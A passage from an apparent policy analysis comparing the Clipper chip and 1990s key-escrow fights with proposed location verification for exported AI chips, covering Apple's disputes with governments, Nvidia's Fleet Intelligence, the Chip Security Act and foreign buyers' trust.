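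Rare use is also a policy that officials could change. If inspectors wanted to check every chip every day, or to open all the signatures from a site to see whether some chips had answered twice, the trustees would have to put their shares on connected machines. Most of the objections from 1997 would then apply to chips. Designers could make frequent use harder by giving each trustee a device that can process no more than, say, 200 signatures a month.

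### If someone steals the opening key anyway

The remaining objection is how much one theft would expose. Abelson and colleagues considered a design in which everyone encrypts keys to a single agent's public key. They thought it simple, and perhaps even provably secure under certain assumptions, but called it "among the worst possible designs" for withstanding failure. The single opening key of a group signature has the same weakness.

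The key would also have to stay secret for a long time. If the chance of theft were 2 per cent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance within ten years would be about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98^10). A thief would still need to collect signatures, perhaps by breaking into the location servers, but a foreign intelligence service might already have recorded years of signatures in the hope of getting the key.

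Dividing the chips into smaller groups, each with its own opening key, would limit the damage from a copied key. If a manufacturer split 2 million chips into 200 groups of 10,000, an insider who copied one key could identify only the 10,000 chips in that group. Every signature would reveal the chip's group, so the manufacturer would have to spread each customer's chips across many groups to keep the group from revealing the customer. Separate keys would not help much if the trustees kept all 200 in the same place and a burglar took them all.

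The trustees could also create a new opening key every three months and destroy the old one. Someone who stole the current key could then identify only the chips behind the latest signatures, which would restore much of the protection that forward secrecy gives telephone users. Investigators could no longer open older signatures either, so they would have to act on suspicions within a few months.

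Changing keys, however, would require the chips to accept a new public key after their owners had bought them. Someone who could forge that update, or get into the manufacturer's source code, might try to replace the key as Juniper's intruder did. The verifier's check would probably catch this unless the intruder also deceived the verifier. Fixing the public key in the silicon would prevent such a replacement, but then nobody could change it if the matching private key were stolen. Recalling chips from data centres around the world would be slow and extremely expensive. Until owners retired the chips, officials would have to either stop collecting their signatures or accept that the thief might be able to identify the chips.

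## What makes companies and users accept access

Guarding an opening key matters only if people use the devices it opens, and hardly anyone used Clipper. The US government never made the chip compulsory, so it had to persuade manufacturers to build it into products and customers to buy those products. Governments have since tried export permits, court orders and secret notices to get companies to provide access, with mixed results.

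### Objections to Clipper

The Commerce Department proposed Clipper as a federal standard in July 1993 and received comments from 22 government organisations, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. NIST acknowledged that nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed the standard. However, the Electronic Frontier Foundation had collected 225 of these 298 comments by email and forwarded them, so the total reflects a well-run campaign more than general opinion. NIST found that over 80 per cent of the comments repeated the foundation's points, so at least 14 commenters outside the campaign agreed with some of them.

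The industry organisations are a better guide to Clipper's prospects, because they included the kinds of company that would have had to make or buy it. Their concerns differed from those of individuals:

| Objection | Industry organisations (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) |
|---|---|---|
| The government had not announced how escrow would work | 19 (86%) | 213 (77%) |
| The cipher was secret | 15 (68%) | 193 (70%) |
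| Escrow might infringe individual rights | 10 (45%) | 199 (72%) |
| The standard came before decisions on encryption policy | 8 (36%) | 181 (66%) |
| It might lead to a ban on other encryption | 5 (23%) | 200 (72%) |

Most of the industry organisations complained about secrecy, and fewer than half raised individual rights. The government partly answered the most common complaint in February 1994, when it named the escrow agents and published the rules for releasing keys, but it kept the cipher classified.

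Four industry organisations and 17 individuals objected that the Clipper standard met no user need. NIST replied that Clipper would protect sensitive government information much better than DES. That gave government agencies a reason to buy it, but a company that mainly feared eavesdropping by competitors could already get DES equipment. One federal organisation withheld its support because it might have had to replace or modify its equipment.

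Time magazine and CNN polled 1,000 Americans in March 1994. By Time's account, two-thirds thought protecting the privacy of phone calls was more important than preserving the police's ability to wiretap them. After the pollsters described Clipper, 80 per cent said they opposed it. Few of them can have known much about the chip beforehand, so that figure depends heavily on the pollsters' description.

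Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, another campaign group, ran a petition that people signed by emailing "I oppose Clipper". The petition supported a letter asking President Clinton to withdraw the proposal on the grounds that even a voluntary standard would reduce privacy and slow innovation. Roughly 50,000 people signed, a large number for an internet petition in 1994, though they were not typical telephone users.

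### AT&T's telephone

Blaze, who worked for AT&T at the time, recalls that the company announced the TSD-3600D in 1992, a box that encrypted telephone calls with DES and had no key escrow. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. It persuaded AT&T to replace DES with Clipper, and in return agreed to buy a significant quantity of the new model, the TSD-3600E. AT&T recalled the DES version, which quickly disappeared from the market.

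The Clipper version cost more than $1,000. According to contemporary accounts, the Justice Department ordered about 9,000 devices, which would have cost at least $9 million at that price. NIST confirmed that some of the money for government purchases would come from a fund of assets seized from criminals. The same AT&T business unit also made secure telephones for the government, so it had another reason to please officials.

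No other company marketed a full product based on Clipper. A government order was enough to bring one device to market, but private customers had few people they could call securely, because a Clipper telephone encrypted a conversation only if the other person had a compatible one. Denning had hoped that large government purchases would encourage others to buy the same equipment, but 9,000 telephones, mostly in government offices, were too few to have that effect.

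Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed because of its price even if the government had solved the problems of trust and security. By the 1990s, software could encrypt data at almost no extra cost per user, whereas Clipper required a special chip. This explanation fits the poor sales, but nobody can tell how much escrow itself reduced them. The best test would have been to compare them with sales of the DES version, which was also expensive and needed a compatible device at the other end, but the recall made that impossible. Perhaps few people would have paid $1,000 for either version.

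### Export permission in return for escrow

The government had more influence over companies that wanted to sell abroad. American law treated encryption as a munition. Companies could sell strong encryption freely inside the United States but needed a State Department licence to export it, and even offering free encryption software for download required a licence. Most exported mass-market software therefore used keys of only 40 bits. Many companies didn't want to maintain a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, so the export rules also discouraged strong encryption at home.

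On 17 August 1995 the Clinton administration offered to let companies export software with 64-bit keys if approved agents held copies of the keys. A 64-bit key has about 16.8 million times as many possible values as a 40-bit one. The offer also removed the need for special hardware, which had made Clipper expensive.

However, software is easy to alter. NIST listed the resulting difficulties in two discussion papers, which a privacy campaigner forwarded to the cypherpunks mailing list (Banisar, 1995, *NIST Key Escrow Papers*). Manufacturers would have to stop users from disabling escrow with a small change to the program, or encrypting a message twice to get the effect of a longer key. NIST suggested that a product could be designed not to work until its keys were in escrow. It had not yet decided who could be an escrow agent, who would pay or who would be liable if an agent wrongly released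 a key.

NIST also wanted to prevent escrowed products from working with products that had no escrow. This would have closed a loophole but made the escrowed products less useful, because customers could not have exchanged encrypted messages with anyone who used ordinary software such as PGP, which was free. The administration hoped to finish its rules by the end of 1995, but the industry showed little enthusiasm, and by the following spring officials were working on a different plan.

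Lotus, a software company owned by IBM, accepted a narrower form of access. In January 1996 it announced that the export version of its Notes program would use 64-bit keys but send 24 bits of each key encrypted with the NSA's public key. The agency could recover those 24 bits and search for the other 40, as it could with earlier exported versions, while anyone else would have to search all 64. This let Lotus sell stronger protection to foreign customers without reducing the NSA's access, and no escrow agent had to keep a copy of anyone's key.

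In May 1996 an interagency group published a broader plan, which critics called "Clipper III". A national system of certification authorities would vouch for users' public keys only if the users had placed their private keys in escrow, though some large organisations could hold their own keys. People who wanted certification would accept escrow as a condition of getting it, so the government would no longer have to persuade them to want escrow itself.

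Ten days later, the National Research Council published a report on encryption policy that Congress had requested. Thirteen of the sixteen committee members had received classified briefings, so officials could not easily dismiss the committee's advice as uninformed. The committee recommended that no law should bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption, and that the government should gradually relax export controls. It advised the government to try escrow in its own systems instead of pushing the market to adopt it.

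The committee also distinguished stored files from communications. A company has good reason to keep a spare key to its accounting records, because it may lose the records if it loses the only key. Businesses had much less reason to want escrow for communications, since a caller who loses the session key for a telephone call can call again. Yet Clipper's designers cared most about live wiretaps.

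The administration offered companies another bargain in October 1996. For two years, they could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop key recovery, the newer name for escrow, and showed regular progress. The next day, IBM and ten other companies announced an alliance to develop it, and dozens more later joined. But companies gave up little by making the promise. They could export 56-bit products immediately and had up to two years to deliver key recovery, and customers still did not have to choose a product that had it.

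The bargain soon lost its value. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation showed that a machine costing less than $250,000 could find a 56-bit DES key in under three days. In September the administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit exports. Meanwhile, more than half of the House of Representatives signed on to a bill that would have relaxed the controls much further. In January 2000 new rules allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a technical review.

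Police could still get evidence after that. Blaze cites an official report on American wiretaps in 2010, which found that investigators encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 cases and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence they wanted. Encryption affected more wiretaps later in the decade as encrypted messaging spread, so officials were right to expect a problem, but it came much later than they had warned.

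### Compelling Apple to help

After the export bargain ended, governments turned to legal orders. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into the work iPhone of one of the two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. His employer, the county government, owned the phone and consented to the search. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes and imposed delays between guesses. The order required Apple to write software that would turn off these protections so that the FBI could try every passcode.

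Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger other iPhones and that the law the government relied on, the All Writs Act of 1789, did not give a court this power. Later that month, another magistrate judge, in New York, agreed with Apple's reading of the Act in a drug case. The Justice Department withdrew the California case in March, after an outside contractor found a way into the phone, so no appeal court decided whether a judge could make Apple write such software. Its inspector general later found that the FBI had not exhausted its own options before going to court.

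Public opinion was less hostile to access than in Time's 1994 poll. The Pew Research Center found that 51 per cent of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38 per cent thought it should not. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 46 per cent agreed with Apple and 35 per cent disagreed. Pew asked about one phone in a terrorism investigation, and the results suggest that the example in a question can affect answers as much as people's general view of privacy does. Neither poll measured whether customers would stop buying iPhones if Apple complied.

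The British government had a stronger law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Under it, a minister can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to provide data, and the company may not reveal that it has received one. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice covering encrypted backups from users anywhere in the world. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that prevents Apple from reading most of a customer's stored data.

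Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain that month and said existing British users would eventually have to turn it off. In August the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But in October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued another notice in September, this time limited to British users.

Apple's withdrawal of the stronger encryption setting in Britain gave investigators there part of what they wanted, even without a new way into encrypted backups. Apple holds the keys to ordinary iCloud backups and can supply their contents when the law requires it. British customers who would have chosen the stronger setting therefore lost protection that customers elsewhere kept.

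The European Union has so far relied more on planning than on orders. In June 2025, the European Commission published a roadmap for lawful access to data and planned a separate technology roadmap on encryption for 2026. The Commission aims to give Europol, the EU's police agency, better decryption tools from 2030. The 2025 roadmap did not require any company to build in access. A related proposal would require messaging services to scan for child sexual abuse material. After more than three years of argument, member governments agreed in November 2025 on a negotiating position that dropped compulsory scanning.

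### When pressure worked

Companies will build in access under some conditions, as they did under the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which Congress passed in October 1994 while Clipper was failing. The act required telephone companies to be able to pick out a suspect's calls and deliver them to investigators with legal authority. Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to existing equipment. The companies complied, though with years of delays and disputes over the details.

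The law avoided Clipper's hardest problem by making a telephone company responsible for decrypting a call only if the company had supplied the encryption and had the information needed to undo it. Customers could still encrypt their own calls.

| Measure | Government's leverage | Ways to avoid it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper, 1993 | Government orders and easier export | DES equipment or free software | One full product, few private buyers |
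| Wiretap law for telephone companies, 1994 | Legal duty, with some public money | Almost none for the company; customers could add encryption | Companies built in access |
| Escrow for export, 1995–98 | Export licences | Foreign or free software | Many promises, little use |
| Order to Apple, 2016 | Court order of uncertain legality | Appeal to a higher court | Government withdrew |
| British notices to Apple, 2025 | Secret legal notice | Withdraw the feature from Britain | British users lost stronger encryption |

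Government leverage over companies was often not enough, because users could switch to other products. Export licences persuaded manufacturers to promise key recovery but gave nobody a reason to use it, and a dissatisfied customer could download a free substitute within minutes. Telephone companies, by contrast, could not move their networks abroad, and ordinary customers rarely knew or cared how the exchange handled wiretaps.

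The availability of free software doesn't explain every case. Apple fought the FBI over a phone that nobody could replace with a free download, and it had the money and legal arguments to do so. The table also consists mostly of cases that became public because someone resisted. It would not include a company that quietly obeyed a secret British notice, so governments may have succeeded more often than the table shows.

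### Why AI chips give the government more leverage

A person who disliked Clipper could copy PGP instead, but nobody can copy an AI chip that way, because making one requires an advanced factory and each additional chip is expensive to make. Blaze's argument that cheap software would always beat expensive hardware therefore doesn't apply to AI chips. An owner might remove or falsify a software location check, but would still need the physical chip.

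Nvidia and a handful of other American companies design most of the leading AI chips, although rival makers abroad could gain from any distrust of American chips. When eight members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) said it would require AI chip makers to include location technology before exporting their chips. A rule that a few companies follow can cover most of the advanced chips in data centres outside China. To cover most encryption software, a government would have had to control thousands of programmers, some of whom gave their work away.

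Export controls also give the government more leverage over AI chips than they did over encryption. In the 1990s a company that refused escrow could still sell a 40-bit version abroad, which many ordinary customers accepted. A data centre that trains large AI models can't easily use a much weaker chip, so its supplier may accept tracking if the alternative is no export licence. Renting a chip over the internet is a closer substitute than a weaker chip, but the government keeps its leverage if the rented chip's owner must also be able to account for it.

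Location checks also avoid the problem that left Clipper owners with few people to call. A chip has to communicate only with the server that checks it, so its usefulness to its owner doesn't depend on how many other chips are tracked. Checking also adds little to the price of a chip. Landmark servers would cost an estimated $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $2.50 to $12.50 per chip if the system covered one million exported chips. A data-centre chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

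A few large makers are easier to regulate, but they can also afford to lobby. Faisal reports that Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose Banks's earlier export bill. Rehman suspects that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association led Congress to lengthen the deadlines in the Chip Security Act, but offers this as an assumption. AI chip companies might therefore get a weaker rule even if they could not avoid one.

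### Nvidia's public and private positions

Nvidia had good reason to resist tracking in August 2025, when it was trying to resume sales of its H20 chip in China. The week Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios confirmed that officials were discussing possible software or physical changes to chips "to do better location-tracking" (Taipei Times, 2025). He said the administration's AI action plan explicitly included the idea.

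Four months later Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence as an optional service. It could indicate which country a chip was in, but Newsroom America notes that Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the service could prevent smuggling. Customers had their own reasons to install it, since it could warn them about faults and overheating. People accept access more readily when the same mechanism is useful to them. The National Research Council drew a similar distinction in 1996, when it expected companies to want recovery of their own files more than access to their calls.

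In November 2026, Representative Bill Foster recalled that Nvidia representatives, in private technical discussions, had reacted to the bill's tracking measures with "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia had not gone that far in public. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, as Reuters reported in 2025, so he could probably follow such a discussion. But he also sponsors the bill, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

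Foster's account only partly conflicts with the industry association's public doubts. The association had called the mandates untested and "potentially infeasible", not impossible. A company might reasonably believe it could build a location check even though nobody had yet tested one against smugglers. The association also spoke for many companies, some of which may have fewer of the necessary identity keys in their chips than Nvidia has. Still, if Foster is right, Nvidia's trade association was publicly questioning whether location checks were feasible while Nvidia's own engineers thought they were.

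Nvidia's later behaviour supports Foster on the narrower point. When Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds on 30 November, it described the software as a tool for verifying "the identity and location" of products for government audits. The software already covered about 100,000 GPUs, which shows that such a system can work for cooperative customers. But that is a small share of the millions of data-centre GPUs that Nvidia has sold, and less than a quarter of the 450,000 chips that one estimate says smugglers took to China in 2024 and 2025. It also doesn't show that the software would work against an owner trying to deceive it.

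According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, the software is free, so the requirement costs customers little money. But Martin expects it to affect Nvidia's partners with business in Southeast Asia, including American firms. One of them, International Computer Concepts of Illinois, has its Asia-Pacific base in Malaysia. A company with customers there might have to explain the new audits to them even if it has never handled a smuggled chip.

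Nvidia also had less to lose in China by then. Faisal reports that it had stopped selling licensed H200 chips there and had told investors not to expect any revenue from the country, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in its latest quarter. Pressure in Washington had also grown. House lawmakers were investigating Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips, and Mollman describes senators from both parties questioning Huang sharply on 3 December.

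In his written testimony for that hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together. He said Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, a use the company had declined to discuss a year earlier.

Nvidia may also have a commercial reason to prefer a law to a voluntary scheme. If Nvidia alone requires tracking, customers who dislike it can buy from another American chipmaker. A law requiring some check on every advanced chip exported would prevent American competitors from winning those customers by offering chips without one. AT&T had no such protection in 1993, when it gave up its DES telephone while other companies remained free to sell encryption without escrow.

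Nvidia could accept a location check and still oppose stronger controls. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a bill in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. The system would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect. Unlike Fleet Intelligence, such a rule could stop a chip from being used. Nvidia objected most strongly to that power in August 2025, and neither its new tracking requirement nor Foster's account of its private assurances shows that it has changed its position.

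## Whether foreign buyers would trust a chip that one government can open

A law that binds every American chipmaker would not bind Huawei, the Chinese company that makes the best-known alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, so foreign buyers who disliked the law could consider Huawei's chips instead. Critics raised the same worry about Clipper in 1993, when eight industry organisations and 28 individuals told the government that the standard would make American companies less competitive abroad. Ten commenters said foreigners would not accept the technology while its cipher was secret. NIST replied that companies could still make other encryption products, and that overseas sales would depend partly on other countries' import rules.

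### Who would buy Clipper abroad?

A Senate subcommittee then asked why any foreign customer would want the chip. NIST replied in *Responses to Questions from the Senate Subcommittee on Technology and the Law* (1994) that a government with little technical expertise, and more dangerous enemies than the United States, might regard American eavesdropping as "a price worth paying" for protection against its neighbours or domestic opponents. NIST did not expect many such buyers. It thought private customers were a larger market. Some would "steer clear" because the US government kept access, but a pay-television company, for example, wants to stop people from watching without paying and has little reason to worry about American spies.

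NIST's reasoning also applies to AI chips. A defence ministry has much more reason than a commercial rental firm to worry that an American official could identify its chips.

Foreign governments did not necessarily object to escrow itself. In 1994 Statewatch's *Controlling the airwaves* relayed reports that Britain, on the advice of its signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, was close to adopting a modified version of Clipper in which a third party would hold the keys. That November the foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, told Parliament that Britain had "no plans" to use Clipper (Hansard, 1994). Both accounts could be true, because a British escrow system would not have needed an American chip.

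Some of the suspicion rested on mistakes. The Independent quoted Stephen Dorril, a writer on the intelligence services, as claiming that the American plan was meant to aid economic espionage. The newspaper also reported that people who used other encryption would lose access to the "information superhighway", although Clipper was voluntary. Clipper's foreign reputation therefore depended less on its actual terms than on what people thought the NSA might do with it.

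### Moving the keys to another country

The US government had no policy on who should hold the keys to a Clipper chip sold abroad. The American escrow agents would have held them by default, because the chips received their keys at an American factory. *International Relations*, a Stanford University course project, described two ways to make the chip more attractive to foreign buyers. Washington could share the family key with foreign governments and perhaps let them hold the unit keys for certain chips. But each government that had the family key would be one step closer to decrypting everyone's Clipper calls, including Americans'.

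Alternatively, manufacturers could have given each foreign market its own family key, so that a French key would reveal nothing about American chips. But a chip rejected any access field it could not check, so French and American Clipper telephones could not have made encrypted calls to each other. International companies would have lost one of the main reasons to buy the telephones.

An appendix to the National Research Council's 1996 report on encryption, *The International Scope of Cryptography Policy*, set out three possible divisions of the keys for escrowed products in general:

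- The United States holds the keys to everything that American companies sell, wherever customers use it.
- Each country holds the keys for its own people.
- The United States and the customer's country can both get the keys.

The council thought a close ally was very unlikely to announce that its citizens and industries were open to American spying, which ruled out the first and third options for most governments. Senior officials had told the council in late 1994 that the first option was probably feasible, but by late 1995 they had backed away from that view. They now proposed to accept escrow agents certified by foreign governments that had formal agreements with the United States.

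Only the second option treated countries equally, but it had a serious drawback for the United States, because American intelligence agencies could not have obtained a key without a foreign escrow agent learning of the request. The council also doubted that foreigners would believe the keys had moved abroad. If an American factory generated the keys using a classified design, a foreign customer could not be sure that nobody in the United States had kept a copy.

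### The search for an international agreement

The Clinton administration nevertheless tried to build a worldwide system. In a November 1996 cable, published as *Transcript of a Signal From Washington to the US Embassies* (1996), the US State Department instructed David Aaron, the president's new envoy for cryptography, to promote "a global key recovery architecture". It also told him to consider the national interest in keeping American firms strong in foreign encryption markets.

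American officials offered Britain more generous terms than Clipper's original ones, according to the *Transcript of a US Presentation given at a US/UK Government Meeting* held in London that winter. Users would deposit keys with private companies in the United States or abroad, and the US government could recognise a foreign key holder that both governments accepted. If Britain needed data whose key was in America, the United States expected to send the decrypted text promptly.

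In January 1997 Aaron told a cryptography conference in San Francisco that every government he had consulted supported the principle of lawful access. Many wanted stricter controls than the United States had, but many also suspected that American policy was designed to win a commercial advantage. His instructions show that commerce was at least one of the policy's aims.

Aaron hoped that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 29 mostly rich countries, would support lawful access in its guidelines. The OECD's *Recommendation concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy* (1997), adopted that March, stated that national policies "may" allow access to keys or decrypted data, but took no position on whether governments should pass laws to require it. Statewatch's *EU* reported the outcome as a rejection of an American plan that Britain and France had backed.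 In fact, the OECD left each country free to adopt escrow but declined to recommend it, which was still a defeat for a policy that needed many countries to act together.

Governments that liked escrow also disagreed about who should hold the keys. European officials had considered a common escrow standard but could not settle this question, according to a trade newspaper quoted in *International Escrow, and Other Nation's Crypto Policies?*, part of a guide written by privacy activists. France and the Netherlands wanted national governments to hold the keys.

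American officials remained publicly optimistic. In September 1997, Deputy Assistant Attorney General Robert S. Litt told Congress that "a consensus is now emerging throughout much of the world" in favour of key recovery (Litt, 1997). A month later the European Commission published a policy paper aimed at keeping encryption products moving freely within Europe's internal market. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Lambda Bulletin, the Commission doubted that controls would completely stop criminals from using encryption. The paper was not binding, but it ended any realistic prospect of linking American escrow to a European system.

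### A forecast that persuaded Washington

Lost foreign sales may have done more to end the escrow policy than any flaw in the technology. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed 11 people who took part in the debate, including officials, campaigners and a leading encryption executive. They concluded that industry's fear of losing markets abroad was the deciding factor. Bruce McConnell, who helped lead the White House's work on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor", but Richard George of the NSA gave more weight to court rulings and public concern about privacy.

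The interviews took place more than twenty years later, and about four in five of the people approached did not take part. The interviews are good evidence of what persuaded officials, but they don't show that foreign buyers would have refused escrowed products. A 1993 industry survey counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones, so customers had alternatives, but it did not measure how many would switch. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former chief lawyer, told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at the industry's claim. He thought companies might have sold escrowed products in Turkey, for example, by keeping the keys there under the control of Turkish courts.

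Some recent accounts treat the forecast losses as fact. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says American companies suffered "reputational damage and commercial losses" because of Clipper, but gives no figures. Only one company sold a full Clipper product, and few people bought it, so direct losses from foreign customers who rejected the chip must have been small. American companies probably lost more from export controls, which kept their stronger products off foreign markets.

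### What suspicion has cost since

The closest thing to a test of hidden access is the Swiss company Crypto AG, which sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 and had many of its machines designed so that the two agencies could easily break their encryption. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. After his release he spoke publicly about his doubts. According to an internal CIA history obtained by the Washington Post and two European broadcasters, several governments, including those of Argentina, Italy and Egypt, then cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran soon resumed buying.

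Suspicion therefore drove away some of Crypto AG's customers, but the company stayed in business until 2018. Confirmation did more damage to the successor firm that had taken over its international business. Switzerland had already suspended the firm's export licences when the Post published the story in February 2020, and the firm dismissed most of its Swiss staff that summer. Its new owner said he had known nothing about the CIA.

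The documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 gave foreign customers a reason to doubt many American companies. Germany's interior ministry cited the disclosures when it ended a contract with the telephone company Verizon in 2014. Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's in a deal worth $4.5 billion. A Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA had ruined Boeing's chances, although the Swedish offer was also cheaper and included more technology transfer.

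Other losses are harder to attribute. In the quarter after the first leaks, orders at the network equipment maker Cisco fell by 18 per cent in China, 25 per cent in Brazil and 30 per cent in Russia, but several of these economies were also slowing. A Cisco executive said the disclosures had not had a material effect overall but were making some customers hesitate. The company later sent some equipment to unrelated addresses to make it harder for the NSA to intercept a particular customer's order.

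The largest estimates of lost sales were forecasts. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimated that American cloud companies might lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years, assuming that they lost 10 or 20 per cent of the foreign market to competitors. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from about $3.1 billion in 2013 to $7.9 billion in 2015. It might have risen faster without the Snowden leaks, but foreign customers did not abandon American cloud services.

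Huawei has faced similar suspicion. Australia, the United States, Britain and others excluded its equipment from their new mobile networks, mainly because they feared that China could make the company help with spying or sabotage. Losing the trust of these customers hurt Huawei far less than the American sanctions that cut off its supply of advanced chips. In 2021 its total revenue fell by 28.6 per cent. Sales of network equipment, which the bans covered, fell by only 7 per cent, while its consumer business roughly halved after the sanctions and the sale of its Honor phone brand.

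These cases suggest that a company under suspicion usually loses sales to governments and other sensitive customers first. Ordinary businesses tend to keep buying if the product is good and the alternatives are worse. But none of the companies sold a product with openly declared access for a foreign government, so it is uncertain how buyers would react to one.

### The unexplained seeds

Secrecy can create distrust even when the product is probably sound. Many digital signatures, including those made with Nvidia's chip identity keys, use a mathematical object called an elliptic curve. In 2000, the US government adopted a set of recommended curves, which the NSA had generated from long numbers called seeds. A scrambling function turned each seed into a value that helped define the curve. This was supposed to show that nobody had chosen the curve for a hidden weakness.

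The NSA did not explain where the seeds came from. If it knew a secret way to attack one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds, published one that gave a weak curve, and claimed the choice was random. Nobody found such a weakness, but after the Snowden leaks Bruce Schneier wrote that he no longer trusted the constants. Many developers moved to a rival curve whose constants had a simple published explanation. That curve was also faster, so distrust was only one possible reason for the move.

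In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its AI models had traced the seeds to an ordinary random-number generator that took its starting value from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer, reproduced the result. A backdoor now looks much less plausible because the seeds appear to be the output of an ordinary program. The NSA could have prevented much of the suspicion by publishing that program in 2000.

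Designers could avoid this mistake in openable identities by publishing how they chose every constant. But explaining the curves publicly would not have removed the main objection to Clipper or to an American opening authority, which is that both openly reserve access for one government.

### The H20 dispute

China's response to Nvidia in 2025 is the best recent evidence about trust in AI chips, but American licensing, Chinese industrial policy and security fears all affected sales within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could be disabled remotely or used to track their users. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor with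 the summons, and Nvidia denied that one existed.

CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster, soon connected the dispute to Clipper. *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* presented the Chip Security Act as an escalation of an American pattern that included Clipper and the NSA's collection of data from internet companies. It claimed that the government had wanted Clipper in "all electronic devices" and that the new bill included a remote kill switch. But Clipper was voluntary, and the 2025 bill only called for a study of ways to modify smuggled chips.

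Some of the article's suspicion also had a factual basis. Reuters had just reported that American investigators secretly placed tracking devices in selected shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. These trackers were separate from the chips, with some hidden in packaging, and were not evidence that the chips contained anything similar. But a Chinese buyer could reasonably conclude that the United States was willing to track hardware without telling its owner.

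| Date | Decision | Effect on Nvidia's sales |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington requires a licence for the H20 | Sales to China stop |
| July 2025 | Washington says it will grant licences; China summons Nvidia | Sales can legally resume, but buyers hesitate |
| September 2025 | Chinese regulators reportedly tell large companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip | The dispute extends beyond the H20 |
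| November 2025 | China reportedly bars foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres | AMD and Intel also lose sales |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to allow exports of the stronger H200, for a share of the revenue | Sales need approval from both governments |

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, partly because customers rushed to buy before the restriction. In the quarter that ended in October, after Washington relented, it sold about $50 million worth. Nvidia's finance chief blamed "geopolitical issues" and growing competition in China. In February 2026 the company said it had not yet earned anything from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would allow imports. By late 2026 it had stopped selling licensed H200s there.

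American licensing explains the halt between April and July 2025, but not why the H20 sold so poorly afterwards. Security fears may have contributed. The H20's design had not changed since Chinese companies spent billions on it in the spring, but American politicians had begun to discuss tracking and disabling chips.

Industrial policy probably mattered at least as much. A ban on every foreign chip in state-funded data centres goes well beyond a complaint about one Nvidia product, and it guarantees customers for Huawei and other Chinese makers. The Financial Times reported that regulators acted after judging Chinese chips comparable to those Nvidia was allowed to sell. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, gave Beijing another reason when he said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

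Chinese companies' behaviour suggests they were less worried than their regulators. Chinese buyers of smuggled Nvidia hardware were willing to break American law and sometimes pay high prices. Beijing's security concerns are not merely an excuse to protect Huawei, since it objected to the Pentium III serial number in 1999, when China had no comparable processor of its own. Nobody can say what share of Nvidia's lost sales those concerns caused.

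### Buyers outside China

The Chip Security Act would matter most to legitimate buyers in places such as Malaysia, India, the Gulf states and the European Union. Few seem to have commented publicly on location checks, so the evidence has to come from their other choices.

Gulf companies have accepted extensive American conditions. In 2023 the head of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, told the Financial Times that it was cutting ties with Chinese hardware suppliers because it could not work with both sides. Two years later the US government authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's leading chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Both had strong reasons to agree, since they could not have bought as much comparable computing power elsewhere.

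Malaysia has cooperated with the controls while trying to stay neutral. In July 2025 its government began requiring permits for exports of advanced American AI chips and for shipments passing through the country. Two months earlier, a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use Huawei chips, but withdrew the remarks within a day. Malaysia's permit system shows that a foreign government may be willing to help trace American chips under its own law.

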